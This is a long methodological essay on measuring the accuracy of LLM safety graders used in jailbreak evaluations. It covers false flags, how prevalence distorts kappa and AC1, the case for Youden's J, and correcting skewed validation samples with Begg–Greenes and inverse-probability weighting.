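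Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that a ranking can be wrong even when the grader is equally accurate on each system. In their example, attacks succeed against two systems half the time, and the grader is 80% accurate on both. It makes more false flags on one system and more misses on the other, so the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. They also cite a report that two graders often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harm, a mistake they rarely made with other models. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) notes that changing the grader can also change the measured success rate, even with the same attacks and responses.

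Other work supports the view that false flags are common. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, which introduced StrongREJECT, found that earlier graders greatly overstated how well jailbreaks worked. It traced the problem to attacks that get past a model's safety training but also make the model less capable, so that it complies but gives an answer of little use. In a separate audit from October 2026, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* compared the grader WildGuard with human labels. WildGuard labelled many refusals as compliance but rarely made the opposite error.

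However, the argument for auditing flags applies only to the grader whose flags people labelled. A study that uses the HarmBench classifier counts that classifier's flags, including any on responses that StrongREJECT passed. In the two-grader example, people would never see half of the tested grader's false flags. The audit also can't show whether false flags outnumber misses. *AI Security Leaderboard* labelled both responses its grader flagged and responses it passed, and confirmed far more misses than false flags.

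### Two definitions of a successful jailbreak

StrongREJECT has done much better against other human labels. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) tested it on two datasets and reports both its accuracy and its F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity. In terms of the four cells of the accuracy table,

F1 = 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*)

StrongREJECT's precision was 22% in the audit, but at least 74% on the dataset JailMeter-Eva and at least 81% on the dataset JailbreakQR. On JailMeter-Eva, its accuracy of 93.0% and F1 of 85.0% over 330 responses imply about 23 errors and 65 correct flags. Even if all 23 errors were false flags, its precision would be 74%. The same reasoning gives the minimum for JailbreakQR, where its accuracy was 89.5%.

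The absence of refusals can't explain the gap, because *JailMeter* (2026), which introduced JailMeter-Eva, describes it as a challenging set containing no refusals. The audit's attacks and models may have produced responses that are harder to grade. StrongREJECT also gives a graded score, so its precision depends on where researchers set the threshold.

Part of the difference may be a matter of definition. The published implementation of *StrongREJECT* uses a language model to judge whether a response is a refusal, then to rate how specific and how convincing it is, each on a five-point scale. The audit's labellers rated intent and compliance, and the researchers reduced those ratings to harmful or benign. A model might reply to a dangerous request with a detailed, confident account of a harmless related topic. That reply could score highly for being specific and convincing, while the labellers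 would rightly call it benign.

Other studies define a successful jailbreak differently. *JailMeter* counts an attack as successful only if the response captures the malicious intent and gives a complete answer. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* has labellers separate harmful from non-harmful compliance but counts either as a sign that the model is vulnerable. A harmless answer to a harmful request is therefore a success in that study and, presumably, a false flag in the audit. In the audit, 22% is a fair estimate of how often StrongREJECT's flags match the labellers' idea of harm, but the mismatches include both mistakes by StrongREJECT and differences of definition. Relabelling a few hundred of the false flags by StrongREJECT's own criteria would separate the two.

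### False flags over many attempts

Many studies count an attack as successful if a grader flags any of several responses to the same request. If a grader wrongly flags a share *f* of safe responses, and its errors on different attempts are independent, then a model that gives *K* safe responses in a row will still be counted as broken with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>K</sup>

| False-flag rate | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 392 attempts |
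|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 32.4% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 98.1% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 40.1% | 99.4% | 100% |

The last column comes from a study that Chouldechova and colleagues criticise. It reported a success rate of 89% for a new method and 31% for an older one, but it counted the new method as successful if any of 392 responses was harmful and judged the older one on a single response. Their criticism applies even to a perfect grader, because more responses give more chances of a real success. An imperfect grader also adds false successes. A grader with a specificity of 99% would look excellent in any validation report, but with 392 responses per request it could declare a completely safe model broken on nearly every request.

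In practice, false flags probably accumulate more slowly than this. Responses to the same request resemble each other, so a grader will tend to misjudge many responses to some requests and none to others. False flags still clearly favour attacks that make many attempts, including the one that fell from first to last in the audit.

Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flags are right and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one flag is right rises to about 70% with five flags and 91% with ten. They found that one flag from an attack based on repeated sampling gives very little confidence that the model has done anything harmful.

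### An easier set and a harder one

The audit also produced two new test sets, selected in opposite directions. For ReliableBench, Schwinn and colleagues kept the 41 of 100 requests whose responses the graders had judged most accurately, which raised average accuracy to 70%. For JudgeStressTest, they started from a balanced dataset and kept the 971 responses on which at most one of the four graders had matched the human label.

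ReliableBench resembles a validation set of clear cases, except that the researchers chose the items based on the graders' results. Some of the improvement must be luck. The 2,746 responses work out to about 27 per request, so the measured accuracy for each request is noisy. Even if all 100 requests were equally hard, picking the 41 with the highest measured accuracy would raise the average by 4 to 9 points, depending on how much the four graders' errors overlap. The reported rise was 13 or 17 points, depending on which starting figure is right. The same requests stayed easier across different models and attacks, which suggests that part of the gain is real, although the researchers chose the requests using those same responses.

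A benchmark with fewer grading errors is useful for comparing attacks, as long as nobody takes 70% to be the graders' accuracy on harm in general. Schwinn and colleagues warn that safety evaluations may already favour the kinds of harm that are easy to grade. Dropping the 59 hardest requests would strengthen that tendency. They also describe ReliableBench as a set on which graders strongly agree, but their results show that agreement is a poor guide to accuracy. On several requests, the graders were nearly unanimous but consistently disagreed with the human labels. Similarly, when Kohli's nine models all agreed on an item, they were right only 91% of the time, whereas independent graders would have been right almost every time.

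The four graders used to define JudgeStressTest are guaranteed low scores on it, averaging at most 25%. To check whether the responses are also hard for a grader that had no part in the selection, the researchers left out each grader in turn and looked at the responses that the other three had all got wrong. The left-out graders, whose overall accuracy was 51% to 59%, were right on only 17% to 30% of these.

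The audit contains direct evidence that the graders share errors. If four graders were each right 55% of the time and erred independently, about 24% of responses would receive at most one correct verdict, but in the audit 35% did. Graders that flagged almost everything StrongREJECT had flagged would produce this pattern, because they would all be right on the harmful half of the data and all wrong on the safe half.

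Mistakes in the human labels would also look like shared errors, since every competent grader would disagree with a wrong label. If 5% of the labels in the balanced set were wrong, 137 responses would be mislabeled, and these would tend to end up in JudgeStressTest. They could make up as much as 14% of it, and a grader that judged them correctly would be marked wrong.

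## How the share of harmful items changes accuracy, precision and kappa

Schwinn and colleagues had people label 6,642 responses. A grader that never flagged anything would have been right on 78% of them, but on only half of the balanced set drawn from them. It would have detected no harm in either set, and its accuracy differs only because the share of harmful responses does.

Three quantities determine every rate in a grader's two-by-two table: its sensitivity *s*, its specificity *c*, and the prevalence π. If *f* is the share of responses that the grader flags, then:

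- *f* = π*s* + (1 − π)(1 − *c*)
- Accuracy = π*s* + (1 − π)*c*
- Precision = π*s* / *f*
- κ = 2π(1 − π)*J* / [π(1 − *f*) + (1 − π)*f*]

The last line is the usual definition of kappa, rewritten using Youden's J. All three measures contain π, so they change with the prevalence even if the grader's error rates stay the same.

The table below shows how accuracy, precision and kappa for the HarmBench classifier change with the share of harmful responses. Sensitivity and specificity are fixed at 97.4% and 84.0%, the classifier's values on Gao's validation set, where 45.3% of responses were harmful.

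| Harmful responses | Accuracy | Precision | Kappa | Accuracy of a grader that never flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45.3% | 90.1% | 83.5% | 0.80 | 54.7% |
| 10% | 85.4% | 40.4% | 0.50 | 90.0% |
| 5% | 84.7% | 24.3% | 0.34 | 95.0% |
| 1% | 84.2% | 5.8% | 0.09 | 99.0% |

Precision changes the most. In 10,000 responses of which 100 are harmful, the classifier correctly flags about 97 and wrongly flags 1,579. It still wrongly flags 16% of the safe responses, but there are now 99 safe responses for every harmful one.

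Accuracy falls only slightly because it is an average of sensitivity and specificity weighted by prevalence, and when harm is rare, nearly all the weight is on specificity. If the classifier caught half as many harmful items, its accuracy in the bottom row would drop from 84.2% to 83.7%. A grader that never flags anything has higher accuracy than the classifier in every row but the first.

The lower rows are probably too pessimistic for ordinary chatbot traffic. The safe responses in HarmBench's validation set are answers to harmful requests, while most safe responses in ordinary use answer harmless ones, such as requests for recipes or spreadsheet help, and should be easier for the classifier to recognize as safe. If its specificity were 99% on such traffic, its precision at 1% prevalence would be about 50% instead of 6%.

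### Why kappa falls

Kappa exposes labellers who score well by chance or by always giving the same answer. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* gives an invented example in which observer C answers "no" every time, yet agrees with observer A as often as observer B does, because A often answers "no" too. A fourth observer, whose answers are unrelated to A's, still agrees with A on 68% of subjects. Kappa is correctly zero for both C and the fourth observer, because neither agrees with A more often than chance would predict.

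But the correction leads to two paradoxes, which Feinstein and Cicchetti identified in 1990 and Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014) describe in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*. The first is that kappa can be low even when agreement is high, if most items belong to one class. In the table above, for example, agreement is 84% but kappa is 0.09.

The algebra shows why. Once harm is much rarer than false flags, kappa is roughly 2π*J*/(1 − *c*), so halving the prevalence roughly halves kappa. Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens (2015), in *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies*, calculated how strongly kappa responds to each quantity when 1% of cases are positive and two raters each have a sensitivity and specificity of 95%. Kappa is then 0.14. One more percentage point of prevalence raises it by about 0.12, one more point of specificity by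 0.026, and one more point of sensitivity by 0.003. (They compare two equally fallible raters. A single rater with these error rates, compared with correct labels, would have a kappa of 0.26.)

This makes the usual verbal scales for kappa misleading. Erdmann et al. quote one in which values below 0.40 are poor and values of at least 0.75 are excellent. On that scale, the HarmBench classifier's kappa is excellent on its validation set but poor on a set with 5% harmful items.

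When nearly every item has the same label, kappa is almost useless. Gao encountered this when checking whether 80 responses were still harmful after being altered to change a grader's verdict. Two annotators agreed on 75 of them, and all 80 turned out to be harmful. Kappa would have been zero or slightly negative, as if the annotators had been guessing, no matter which of them gave each of the five dissenting labels. Yet the same annotators had recognised 12 of 12 and 11 of 12 harmful responses in a preliminary check. Gao therefore reported the raw agreement instead of kappa.

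Kappa is also very noisy when one label is rare. If a grader and an annotator each find the same single harmful response in a set of 100, their kappa is 1. If the grader also flags one harmless response, kappa drops to 0.66. In simulations by Erdmann and colleagues, two raters with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity judged 200 cases. The standard error of kappa was 0.02 when half the cases were positive, 0.05 when 10% were, and 0.22 when 1% were.

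The second paradox is that kappa can be higher when the two labellers use "harmful" at different rates than when they use it equally often. Suppose human annotators find 20 harmful responses in 100, and two graders each agree with them on 80:

| | Correct flags | False flags | Misses | Share flagged | Kappa | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20% | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Grader B | 20 | 20 | 0 | 40% | 0.55 | 0.75 |

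Grader A reports the right harm rate and grader B reports double that rate, but B has the higher kappa. This ranking looks absurd if the two labellers are meant to be interchangeable, but more reasonable if one set of labels is correct. A gets the right total only because it misses half of the harmful responses and flags an equal number of safe ones, while B is better at telling the two apart.

Vach and Gerke (2023) argue in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* that people have exaggerated kappa's problems. If two raters each say "yes" to 90% of items, the lowest agreement they can have is 80%. For raters who each say "yes" half the time, 80% agreement would be fairly good. Any sensible measure of agreement therefore has to account for prevalence.

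That is a good defence of kappa as a description of one set of labels, but it doesn't justify applying the number to another set. Erdmann and colleagues cite a study in which four physicians examined 24 patients for a particular sign in the chest, with a kappa of 0.50. The physicians' results are consistent with a sensitivity of 92%, a specificity of 93% and a prevalence of 10%. With the same sensitivity and specificity, kappa would be 0.10 if only 1% of the patients for whom the examination was meant had the sign.

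Writers disagree about whether the sample should be balanced. The teaching page *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa* suggests having similar numbers of positive and negative cases, because uneven numbers reduce kappa at the same level of agreement. Erdmann and colleagues reject this advice because a kappa from a balanced sample applies only to a balanced population. They are right about kappa, but the dispute matters less for graders. When a gold standard is available, Erdmann and colleagues recommend sensitivity and specificity instead of kappa, and a developer who has those two rates can calculate kappa for any prevalence from the formula above.

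### Statistics that stay high when harm is rare

The best-known replacement for kappa is AC1, which the statistician Kilem Gwet proposed in the early 2000s. Gwet complained in *Statistical Methods For Inter-Rater Reliability Assessment* (2002) that kappa's sensitivity to prevalence makes it unstable and hard to interpret. AC1 keeps kappa's form but changes the correction for chance:

AC1 = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − γ) / (1 − γ), where γ = 2*q*(1 − *q*)

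Here *q* is the average of the two labellers' rates of saying "harmful". Gwet assumes that labellers are certain about some items and toss a fair coin for the rest. The estimated share of coin-toss items is 4*q*(1 − *q*), and the labellers should agree by luck on half of them. If nearly all the labels are the same, the estimated share is small, so the formula subtracts very little for chance agreement.

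AC1 is usually closer than kappa to what people expect from the raw agreement. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, which Gwet co-wrote, covers diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder by four pairs of raters. The pairs agreed on 88% to 100% of cases. The lowest kappa was 0.57, and AC1 for the same pair was 0.76. Afrasyab also reported AC1 beside kappa in the study of medical chatbots, because approving labels were so common. The two measures barely differ for the two independent clinicians in that study, where AC1 works out at 0.50 and kappa is 0.47.

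Vach and Gerke object that AC1 subtracts the wrong quantity, because γ is the rate at which two independent labellers would disagree. At a fixed level of agreement, AC1 rises as the labels become more lopsided, whereas kappa falls. AC1 can also be close to 1 for labellers whose verdicts are unrelated. In their example, two raters who each say "yes" to 90% of items and disagree as often as possible have an AC1 of 0.76.

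Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend a different statistic, B, which Bangdiwala devised. They found it more stable than kappa across a range of prevalences. If *a* is the share of responses that are correctly flagged and *d* is the share that are correctly passed, B is (*a*² + *d*²)/*p*<sub>e</sub>. They also describe Cicchetti and Feinstein's own remedy, which is to report agreement separately for each class. Agreement on harmful responses is the F1 score. Agreement on safe responses uses the same formula with correct passes in place of correct flags, which gives 2*d* / (2*d* + *b* + *c*), where *b* is the share of false flags and *c* is now the share of misses.

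A useful check on all these statistics is to calculate them for a grader that never flags anything. The table shows the results at prevalences of 45.3%, 10% and 1%.

| Statistic | HarmBench classifier | Grader that never flags |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 0.80, 0.50, 0.09 | 0, 0, 0 |
| AC1 | 0.80, 0.80, 0.81 | 0.30, 0.89, 0.99 |
| B | 0.82, 0.82, 0.84 | 0.55, 0.90, 0.99 |
| Agreement on harmful (F1) | 0.90, 0.57, 0.11 | 0, 0, 0 |
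| Agreement on safe | 0.90, 0.91, 0.91 | 0.71, 0.95, 0.99 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.91, 0.91, 0.91 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 |
| Youden's J | 0.81, 0.81, 0.81 | 0, 0, 0 |

The classifier's AC1 and B change little as the share of harmful responses changes. But when 10% or fewer of the responses are harmful, both are higher for the grader that flags nothing than for the classifier, so they are bad statistics for choosing a safety grader. Class-specific agreement reveals that grader's failure, as long as the developer reports agreement on both harmful and harmless responses. However, agreement on harmful responses depends on prevalence almost as much as precision does.

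### The case for Youden's J

Only the last two rows are independent of prevalence, and they contain the same information, because balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, or (*J* + 1)/2. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that developers should use it to choose graders. Their reason is that most people use a grader to compare models. The share of responses a grader flags can be written as

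*f* = (1 − *c*) + *J*π

so if one model's harm rate is higher than another's by some amount, the measured gap is *J* times that amount. For models with harm rates of 10% and 5%, the HarmBench classifier would report 24.1% and 20.0%. Both rates are far too high, but the gap is 4.1 points, or 81% of the true one.

Which grader scores higher can depend on the statistic. In one of their examples, from a real but unpublished dataset, 83 of 1,000 responses break the rules. Grader A catches 63 of them with 133 false flags, and grader B catches 47 with 69 false flags. B scores higher on accuracy, on F1 and on kappa (0.42 against 0.38), but A scores higher on J (0.61 against 0.49). The ranking by kappa can also reverse when the share of harmful items changes. A grader with the error rates of the one in the invented population would have a lower kappa than the HarmBench classifier on a set with 45%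 harmful items (0.72 against 0.80), but a higher kappa on a set with 10% (0.67 against 0.50).

Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 contests in which a developer picks one of three graders to rank five models. Developers who used balanced accuracy picked the grader that ranked the models best in 75% of contests, compared with 71% for macro-F1 (the average of the two class-specific agreements), 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. The simulation drew each grader's sensitivity and false-flag rate at random between 0 and 1, so about half of the graders were worse than random guessing. The differences between the statistics are likely to be smaller when developers choose among competent graders.

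Flag rates vary by chance, so a grader's ability to tell two models apart depends on its flag rate, *f*, as well as on J. The number of responses needed to detect a small difference in harm rates is proportional to *f*(1 − *f*)/*J*², so a grader that flags less can make up for a lower J. This weakens another of the paper's examples, in which 200 of 1,000 responses are positive. Grader A catches 50 with 20 false flags, and grader B catches 40 with none. The paper calls A the better choice because its J is 0.225 and B's is 0.20. But for two models with harm rates near 20%, A would need about a third more responses than B to detect the same small difference. In the example with 83 violations, the two graders would need almost the same number.

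A second objection is that J weights sensitivity and specificity equally, although at 1% prevalence a percentage point of specificity affects 99 times as many responses as a point of sensitivity. If the HarmBench classifier were used as a live filter at that prevalence, with the same error rates, it would flag 17% of all traffic and 94% of its flags would be wrong, but its J would still be 0.81. Collot and colleagues accept that a grader with higher balanced accuracy may have worse precision, and they advise looking at the full table too.

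Estimates of J can also be imprecise, even though J doesn't depend on prevalence. In a random sample of 1,000 responses with ten harmful ones, missing one more harmful response lowers J by 0.10.

J is still the best single measure in the table for comparing models, because it is zero for a grader that gives every item the same label and doesn't change with the share of harmful items. For a filter, precision at the expected share of harmful items is more informative.

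### None of them corrects for easy items

J depends on which harmful responses are in a set, but not on how many. The table below shows the invented grader's results on three sets that all have 10% harm, so prevalence can't explain any of the differences.

| Statistic | Clear items only | Target population | Borderline items only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youden's J | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.5% | 85.5% | 70.0% |
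| Kappa | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| AC1 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Agreement on harmful | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| Agreement on safe | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.87 |

Every statistic is too high on the clear items and too low on the borderline ones. They are all calculated from the same four cells of the confusion matrix, which don't record how hard the items were. So if a set consists of blatant harm and plain refusals, balancing it or switching from kappa to J won't correct the inflated scores.

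The same thing happens when the responses come from a different model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large grade answers to biology exam questions as correct or incorrect. Its J was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3, and the 95% interval for the difference was 0.13 to 0.46. For a second grader, Gemma 4, the values were 0.53 and 0.18. On maths questions the gaps were smaller and could have been due to chance. Collot and colleagues' argument assumes that a grader's error rates are the same for every model it compares, which they list as a limitation. That assumption failed in the biology test. A developer who had measured J only on Qwen's answers would have greatly overestimated how well the grader judged Gemma's.

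## Recovering a grader's true error rates from a selected sample

Developers who know how likely each response was to get a label can often correct for a skewed validation set with simple arithmetic, but they cannot correct for it by choosing a different statistic. The standard correction comes from a 1983 paper by Colin Begg and Robert Greenes on partial verification in medical studies.

Their method uses the quantities that partial verification does not bias. If reviewers label all the flagged responses and a random 5% of the rest, the share of harmful responses they find in each group is still right on average. The labeled sample misrepresents only the relative sizes of the two groups, and the developer knows the true sizes because the grader has already processed every response.

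Let *N*<sub>1</sub> and *N*<sub>0</sub> be the numbers of responses that the grader flagged and didn't flag, whether or not anyone labelled them. Let *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>0</sub> be the harmful shares among the labelled responses in each group. Multiplying each share by the size of its group gives the estimated numbers of harmful responses caught and missed, so:

- Sensitivity = *N*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>1</sub> / (*N*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>1</sub> + *N*<sub>0</sub>*p*<sub>0</sub>)
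- Specificity = *N*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>) / [*N*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>) + *N*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)]

For the invented grader, the average result of labelling every flagged response and 5% of the others is:

| | Labelled harmful | Labelled safe | Harmful, scaled up | Safe, scaled up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 752 | 375 | 752 | 375 |
| Not flagged | 12.4 | 431.2 | 248 | 8,625 |

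The labelled columns alone give a sensitivity of 98.4% and a specificity of 53.5%, while the scaled-up columns give the true figures, 75.2% and 95.8%. Because a real sample contains a whole number of misses, the sensitivity estimate would be 75.8% with 12 misses among 444 labels, or 74.3% with 13.

Corrections to real data can be just as large. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) uses the example of a heart scan that 2,688 patients had, of whom 471 also had an angiogram. Among those 471, the scan had a sensitivity of 97.5% and a specificity of 14.4%. The corrected figures are 81.9% and 59.2%. *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (2025), by the same researchers, analyses a test that looks for breast cancer by shining light through the breast. Only 88 of the 900 patients tested had a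 biopsy, and the correction lowers the sensitivity from 78.8% to 29.2%.

### Weighting each response gives the same answer

Another way to correct the sample is to weight each labelled response by 1 divided by its probability of selection. An unflagged response with a 5% chance of selection counts as 20 responses, and a flagged response that reviewers were certain to label counts as one. The 12.4 labelled misses again become 248.

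This method, inverse-probability weighting, is algebraically the same as Begg and Greenes's when the verdict alone determines the chance of selection. If reviewers label *m* of the *N*<sub>0</sub> unflagged responses and find *h* harmful ones, each label gets a weight of *N*<sub>0</sub>/*m*. The estimated number of misses is then *hN*<sub>0</sub>/*m*, which equals *N*<sub>0</sub>*p*<sub>0</sub>. In Arifin and Yusof's simulations, the two methods' average estimates agreed to three decimal places in all 24 settings.

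Weights are convenient because a developer can use them with any statistic, including kappa, and with groups defined by more than the verdict. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) used Jev to search police crash reports for harm to pregnant women and fetuses. Most of Jev's classifications were high-confidence, so a random sample would have consisted mostly of obvious cases. The study over-sampled reports that Jev had given a probability between 0.30 and 0.95, where errors were likely, and then weighted the results to represent the full set of reports. The correction works with any sampling rates that are known and above zero, so researchers can choose how heavily to over-sample.

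The two methods can give different answers when selection depends on many features. Begg and Greenes's method then needs a model that predicts which responses are harmful, while weighting needs one that predicts which responses get labels. Arifin and Yusof also describe a combined method that works if either model is right. Medical researchers usually have to guess how doctors chose patients for the reference standard, but a grader developer who draws the sample by computer knows each response's probability of selection and doesn't need to model it.

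### What the correction assumes

Both methods assume that, among responses with the same verdict and the same recorded features, harmful and safe ones are equally likely to get a label. Statisticians call this "missing at random". Every such group of responses must also have some chance of being labeled, because a group without any labels can't be scaled up.

Suppose users complain about 200 of the invented grader's 8,873 unflagged responses, and 60 of those are harmful. Reviewers label all 200, plus a random 244 of the others, which include about 5 of the remaining 188 harmful responses. They find about 65 misses in 444 labels. Scaling that rate up to all the unflagged responses gives about 1,305 misses and a sensitivity of 37%. The developer can correct this estimate only if the reviewers recorded which responses had drawn complaints. Scaling the two groups separately then gives 60 + 188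 = 248 misses and the correct sensitivity of 75.2%.

Selection by hand is the most likely way to break this assumption. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) simulates people who label only suspicious or borderline items, which it calls a realistic case. If "suspicious" means a score above some threshold, the developer can record the score and correct for it, provided reviewers also label some low-scoring items. But if reviewers skim the responses and label the ones that worry them, harmful responses will probably be labeled more often than safe ones with the same verdict and score.

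In the heart scan data, the corrected sensitivity was 81.9% under the usual assumption. It fell to 71.2% when Arifin and Yusof fitted a model in which the decision to order an angiogram could depend on the disease itself, perhaps through signs that doctors noticed but didn't record. Precision, which the standard correction never changes, rose from 45.7% to 65.5%. We can't tell from the data which assumption is right, because the disease status of the 2,217 patients without an angiogram is unknown.

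One response to this problem is to report a range. The statistician Xiao-Hua Zhou's method uses a ratio, *k*, which is the chance that a diseased patient gets the reference standard divided by the chance that a healthy patient with the same test result does. For a grader, the odds of harm among labelled unflagged responses are *k* times the odds among all unflagged responses. The table applies this to the invented grader, assuming reviewers labelled every flagged response and found harm in 2.8% of the unflagged responses they chose.

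| Chance of a label for a harmful unflagged response, relative to a safe one | Estimated misses | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 482 | 60.9% |
| Equal | 248 | 75.2% |
| Double | 126 | 85.7% |

*k* has to come from judgement, since estimating it would require the missing labels. But a developer who suspects that reviewers favoured harmful-looking responses can at least show how much that would change the estimated error rates.

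### A few misses decide the result

Even when the assumptions hold, the corrected sensitivity can be very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the count of 12 misses in the 5% sample runs from about 6 to 21, so the corrected sensitivity could be from roughly 64% to 86%. Under Begg and Greenes's formula, about 98% of the variance in corrected sensitivity comes from the misses and very little from the 1,127 labels on flagged responses. Specificity is much more precise, with a margin of about 0.4 percentage points either way.

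Cronin and Vickers studied this weakness in detail. The corrected sensitivity of 57% for their hypothetical cancer scan depends on five cancers that biopsies found in patients with normal results. If the biopsies had found only two such cancers, the corrected sensitivity would have been 77%. It would have been 87% with one and 100% with none.

They also simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which the test's area under the curve was 0.750. People with higher test results were more likely to receive the reference standard, and about 10% received it overall. In five repetitions on the same data, the samples contained between zero and four false negatives, and the corrected area ranged from 0.550 to 0.852. The lowest estimate would make the test look nearly useless, and the highest would make it look rather good. The lowest came from a sample with two false negatives and the highest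 from a sample with four, so the estimates didn't simply fall as the number of false negatives rose. The test results of those cases probably matter too, because a diseased person in the lowest tenth of results had a 0.6% chance of verification. Each one verified therefore stood for about 170 people, while one in the fifth tenth stood for about 24.

Over 2,000 repetitions, the corrected area averaged 0.758, close to the true value. But the middle 95% of the estimates ran from 0.577 to 0.860, making them about as imprecise as estimates from a study of 100 people who all had the reference standard. The 95% confidence intervals from bootstrapping (repeatedly resampling the data to see how much the result varies) were too narrow and contained the true value only 77% of the time.

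Reweighting works worst when the sample contains no misses, because zero times any weight is still zero. Cronin and Vickers found a cervical cancer study that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% after verifying 122 of 435 women. A single false negative would have lowered it to 70%. Bootstrapping can't reveal this uncertainty, since resampling data without any misses never produces one.

In such cases, it is better to report a limit. If none of *m* responses chosen at random from a group is harmful, we can be 95% confident that less than about 3/*m* of the group is harmful. Suppose reviewers label 100 of the invented grader's unflagged responses and find no harm, which would happen about 6% of the time. The corrected sensitivity is 100%, but up to 3% of the 8,873 unflagged responses could be harmful, so the developer can say only that sensitivity is at least about 74%.

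Very small samples of unflagged items support even weaker conclusions. In *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026), a language model sorted passages from online platforms' terms and conditions, and a person labeled 60 passages that the model had assigned to a category and 15 that it hadn't. Even if none of those 15 had belonged in a category, up to 18% of all the passages the model left unassigned could have. The paper warns that the 15 passages reveal little about recall, so it does not present its figures as estimates for the whole collection.

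Newer methods don't remove this limit. Arifin and Yusof propose one that draws labelled cases at random, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original study. Cases that were less likely to be verified are proportionately more likely to be drawn. The method calculates sensitivity and specificity from the new sample as usual, repeats the process many times and averages the results. A second version draws equal numbers of diseased and healthy cases. This makes the sensitivity estimate steadier, but precision can't be calculated directly from the new samples.

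Resampling is convenient because it produces complete datasets that researchers can analyse with any standard tool. It was more precise than an earlier resampling method, but usually somewhat less precise than Begg and Greenes's formula. On the breast cancer data, all three methods gave a sensitivity of about 29%.

The simulations also contain a selection effect. With 200 patients, 10% of them diseased, and a true sensitivity of 90%, Begg and Greenes's method estimated the sensitivity at about 83% on average. The researchers had discarded every simulated dataset with an empty cell. A study of this size would contain fewer than one verified false negative on average, so they must have discarded many of the datasets in which the test appeared to miss no cases. This probably explains most of the shortfall, since even the analysis with complete data gave too low an average, about 87%.

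### A correction that raised a safety grader's kappa

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) corrected the validation figures for the safety grader in *MUSE*, a platform for testing models that accept text, images, audio and video. The grader, GPT-5.2, puts each response into one of five classes: full compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal, direct refusal or no usable response. Full compliance was rare, so the researchers over-sampled it. Their sample of 140 graded responses included 50 that the grader had labelled full compliance and 50 it had labelled partial compliance. They then reweighted the results by how often the grader gave each label.

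The table shows the results for full compliance against everything else. The raw accuracy and the reweighted sensitivity are calculated from the paper's other figures.

| Measure | Raw sample | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy | 84% | 98% |
| Precision | 58% | 58% |
| Sensitivity | 94% | about 82% |

A precision of 58% means 29 of the 50 full-compliance labels were right and 21 were wrong. A sensitivity of 94% means the grader missed two cases among the other 90 responses. A kappa of 0.67 and an accuracy of 98% after reweighting imply that the grader labelled roughly 3% to 5% of all responses as full compliance and caught about 82% of the true cases.

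The correction raised kappa and accuracy because the sample contained far too many of the grader's false flags. It raised specificity from 81% to about 98%, which more than offset the drop in sensitivity. The invented grader's kappa also rises when corrected, from 0.64 on equal numbers of flagged and unflagged responses to 0.67.

The accuracy of 98% is barely higher than the roughly 97% that a program would score if it never reported full compliance. The sensitivity of 82% is very uncertain because it depends on two missed responses. If those two have similar weights, sampling error alone would allow anything from under 60% to over 95%.

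Wang and colleagues also reweighted the grader's results for the easier question of whether a response complied, fully or partly, or refused. Kappa rose from 0.57 to 0.63, and accuracy was 89%. They checked another 30 responses on which a content filter had stopped the grader from giving a verdict. People judged all 30 to be refusals, so leaving them out didn't hide any harmful responses.

Other studies with selected samples don't reweight their figures, which is safe only for some measures. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) over-samples rare categories and reports precision and recall instead of accuracy, because accuracy would mostly reflect the sampling choices. That is a good reason to avoid accuracy, but recall from such a sample also needs reweighting.

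Errors in the corrected rates also carry over to anything a developer calculates from them. Some developers use a grader's error rates to adjust the harm rates it reports for other models, for example with the Rogan–Gladen formula. Prediction-powered inference, another adjustment method, uses the labelled sample directly, so it also depends on how that sample was selected.

### Several tests at once

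The correction can handle several tests, with one group for each combination of results. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022) did this in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* for 403 men who each had three screening tests for prostate cancer. Each test had two possible results, so there were eight groups. In each group, the researchers used the share of biopsied men who had cancer to estimate the number of cancers in the whole group. They then combined the groups to calculate each test's sensitivity and specificity.

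Of the 221 men in the study who were negative on all three tests, only one had a biopsy, and he had it because software had spotted a suspicious area on his scan. The method would therefore treat all 221 as having cancer if he had it, and none of them if he didn't. Day and colleagues recommend giving the reference standard to a random share of the people who test negative.

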